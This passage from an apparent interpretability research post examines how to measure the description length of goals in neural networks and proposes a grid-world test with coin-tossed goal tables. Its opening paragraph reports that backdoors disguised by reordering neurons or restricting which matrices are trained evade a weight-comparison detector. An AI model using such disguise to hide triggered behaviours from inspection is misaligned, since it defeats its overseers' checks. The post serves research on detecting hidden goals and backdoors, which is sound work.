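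Different changes to a model's weights can produce the same behaviour, as research on backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) shows. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a fixed procedure for reading the trigger from the weights, which ranked the right trigger first in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tested two disguised versions of a backdoor that made a model mention whales, one made by reordering and rescaling the model's hidden units and the other by training only the matrices that read from its shared activations. Both versions still made the model mention whales on 95 to 98 percent of triggered prompts. The best method based on comparing weights easily found the original backdoor but missed both disguised versions.

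Reordering the neurons changes many weights but not what the model does. Specifying an arbitrary order for 3,072 neurons takes about 31,000 bits, and simply measuring the difference between the two sets of weights would count all of those bits towards the backdoor. A usable measure has to give the same value for every equivalent arrangement.

An experiment from August 2026 shows a similar gap between the length of a change and the length of a mechanism. It used the 67-million-parameter language model and the decomposition described earlier, and trained only one number, the scale of a subcomponent that responds to German. Training on about four tokens of German text reduced the model's predictions of German to chance, with little damage to English. Rank-one adapters on all 24 matrices needed about 32 tokens. Predictions of French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but predictions of Italian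 got worse, apparently because the subcomponent also responds to some Italian.

Identifying the subcomponent takes about 13 bits and specifying its new scale perhaps 8, so a receiver who has the decomposition needs only about 21 bits to make this change. Describing the subcomponent itself takes 12,300 bits. The comparison with adapters also favors the method, because the decomposition had already been trained on a lot of German text. The edit removed a skill, so it doesn't show whether a goal has a similar control.

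### Complexity during reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the description lengths of rival goals. Its agent looks for cheese on a small grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and otherwise it can be anywhere. The agent first learns to move up and left at random, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. The local learning coefficient, which measures how many bits each halving of the tolerated error adds to the description length, jumps at both transitions.

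The second jump includes new skills as well as the difference in length between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", because an agent that goes to the cheese also has to work out where the cheese is in every episode and find a route there. A second paper by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), estimated the coefficient for each layer. The last two layers dominate at first, while the agent ignores what it sees, and the layers that process the image dominate from the second stage on. This suggests that much of the added complexity lies in perception, although layers are too coarse a division to show where a goal is.

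The coefficient also falls late in training, when the agent's behaviour hardly changes. Elliott and colleagues think training keeps simplifying how the weights implement the same policy. Two agents with the same goal could therefore have different measured lengths because one trained longer.

Agents trained the same way can still differ internally. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, the network in 79 percent of 101 training runs came to handle one or two directions to the cheese, such as straight left, differently from the rest. These directions varied from run to run, so a comparison between goals would need many runs of each.

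### A test with known answers

None of this evidence shows how many bits a goal takes, so we have no known value to check a measurement against. One could get around this by training agents whose goals have a known description length. The design below is a suggestion and has not been published.

The agents would move around a grid with objects in 32 colours and two shapes. In a free episode, an agent would find a round object and a square object of the same colour, and only one would carry a reward. Its goal would be a table of the preferred shape for each colour. The experimenter would fill in the table by tossing coins.

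| Length of the goal | Coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | One for the 16 warm colours and one for the 16 cool colours |
| 8 bits | One for each of eight groups of four similar colours |
| 32 bits | One for each colour |

In the remaining episodes, the agent would receive an instruction that named a shape and either a single colour, a group of four colours, or all the warm or cool colours. Because these episodes would be the same for every agent, they would all have to distinguish the same colours, learn the same groupings and navigate equally well, and anyone could test their skills without relying on their goals. The free episodes would show what each agent prefers.

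The simplest approach would be to train one agent on the instructed episodes, copy it, and train each copy on a different table. The change in the weights would give a first idea of where the goal is, and because the copies start from the same weights, one could move a goal component between them. Agents that learn everything together from the start would be a harder and more realistic test.

The experimenter would then decompose each agent on both kinds of episode and look for the components that matter only in the free ones. If the measured length of the goal is a fixed overhead plus an amount proportional to the number of coin tosses,

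$$L(k)=a+b\,k,$$

then going from 8 bits to 32 should add four times as much as going from 2 bits to 8, whatever the overhead $a$. The description length of the remaining components should stay the same. Ideally $b$ would be 1.

Existing ways of counting would probably fail this test. Suppose the agent has one activation for each colour and one activation that makes it prefer round objects to square ones. A single rank-one piece can store the whole table. Its detector has a positive entry for each colour where the agent prefers round objects and a negative entry for every other colour. This works equally well for a regular table and a random one. VPD's penalty on frequent use might split the piece by colour, but it could do that for all three goals. The counts below assume a 256-by-256 matrix and 8 bits per number.

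| Length of the goal | One rank-one piece | One piece per colour | Signs for existing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4,088 | 130,816 | 2 |
| 8 bits | 4,088 | 130,816 | 8 |
| 32 bits | 4,088 | 130,816 | 32 |

The last column shows what a better code might achieve. The instructed episodes should give every agent directions for the individual colours, the groups and the two halves. A receiver who already had these directions would need only a plus or minus sign for each one in the detector, and a few more bits to specify which set of directions to use and where the piece sends its output. The total number of bits would be an estimate of the goal's length given the capabilities. In practice, the detector would not be an exact combination of clean directions, so one would also have to decide how much error to allow and how many bits to use for corrections.

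A code that merely compressed the 4,088 bits could give lengths that grow with the goal, but the differences would be hard to detect. If the lengths varied by 1 percent between agents, or about 41 bits, this variation would exceed the 30-bit difference between the shortest and longest goals. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 10 bits would take about 34 agents at each goal length. The agents should also train until the local learning coefficient levels off, so that differences in late simplification aren't mistaken for differences between goals.

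A second set of agents would test whether the method measures goals specifically or any stored table. These agents would all have 8-bit goals, but each colour would also determine which of two doors opens. The rule for the doors would take 2, 8 or 32 bits, and the agents would need it in every episode. The measured length of the capabilities should grow with the length of this rule, while that of the goal should stay the same.

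### Results that would count against the method

The method would fail most clearly if it measured the same length for all three goals. It would fail almost as badly if the measured length grew with the rule for the doors, because it would then be counting knowledge as part of the goal. If the description length of the remaining components grew with the goal, the method would have assigned some of the goal to the capabilities, and the goal's measured share would be too small.

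Interventions could also expose a wrong answer. Moving the goal component from one copy of the agent to another should make the second agent choose the first one's shapes in most free episodes, without lowering its success in instructed ones. If the second agent keeps its old preferences, the component is incomplete. If it also gets worse at following instructions, the component contains some of its skills. Adversarial masks on the supposedly unused parts should not change the agent's choice of shapes or its success in instructed episodes.

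The measured length should also stay the same when someone reorders the neurons, repeats the decomposition from another random start or allows twice as many subcomponents. VPD has so far found a fairly stable number of subcomponents, but not the same ones each time. If the goal's measured length varied between runs by more than the 30 bits at stake, the method could not give a useful measurement for these agents.

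Two further variations would show how much the obstacles matter. One would decompose the agents on free episodes alone, so that the goal is always in use. If the method then fails, it depends on a contrast between episodes that use the goal and episodes that don't, which most real networks may not provide. The other would leave half the colours out of the decomposition. For a 32-bit goal, the method could then find at most the 16 bits for the colours included, so a confident estimate of 32 would mean that it was measuring something else.

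If the method fails on trained agents, the method may be at fault, or training may not have stored the goal in a separable form. To tell which, the experimenter could also build an agent by hand, with its table in a single known piece. If the method misses that table too, the method is at fault. If it finds the table but fails on the trained agents, that would give some support to Belrose and Pope's view that trained networks have no separate slot for a goal.
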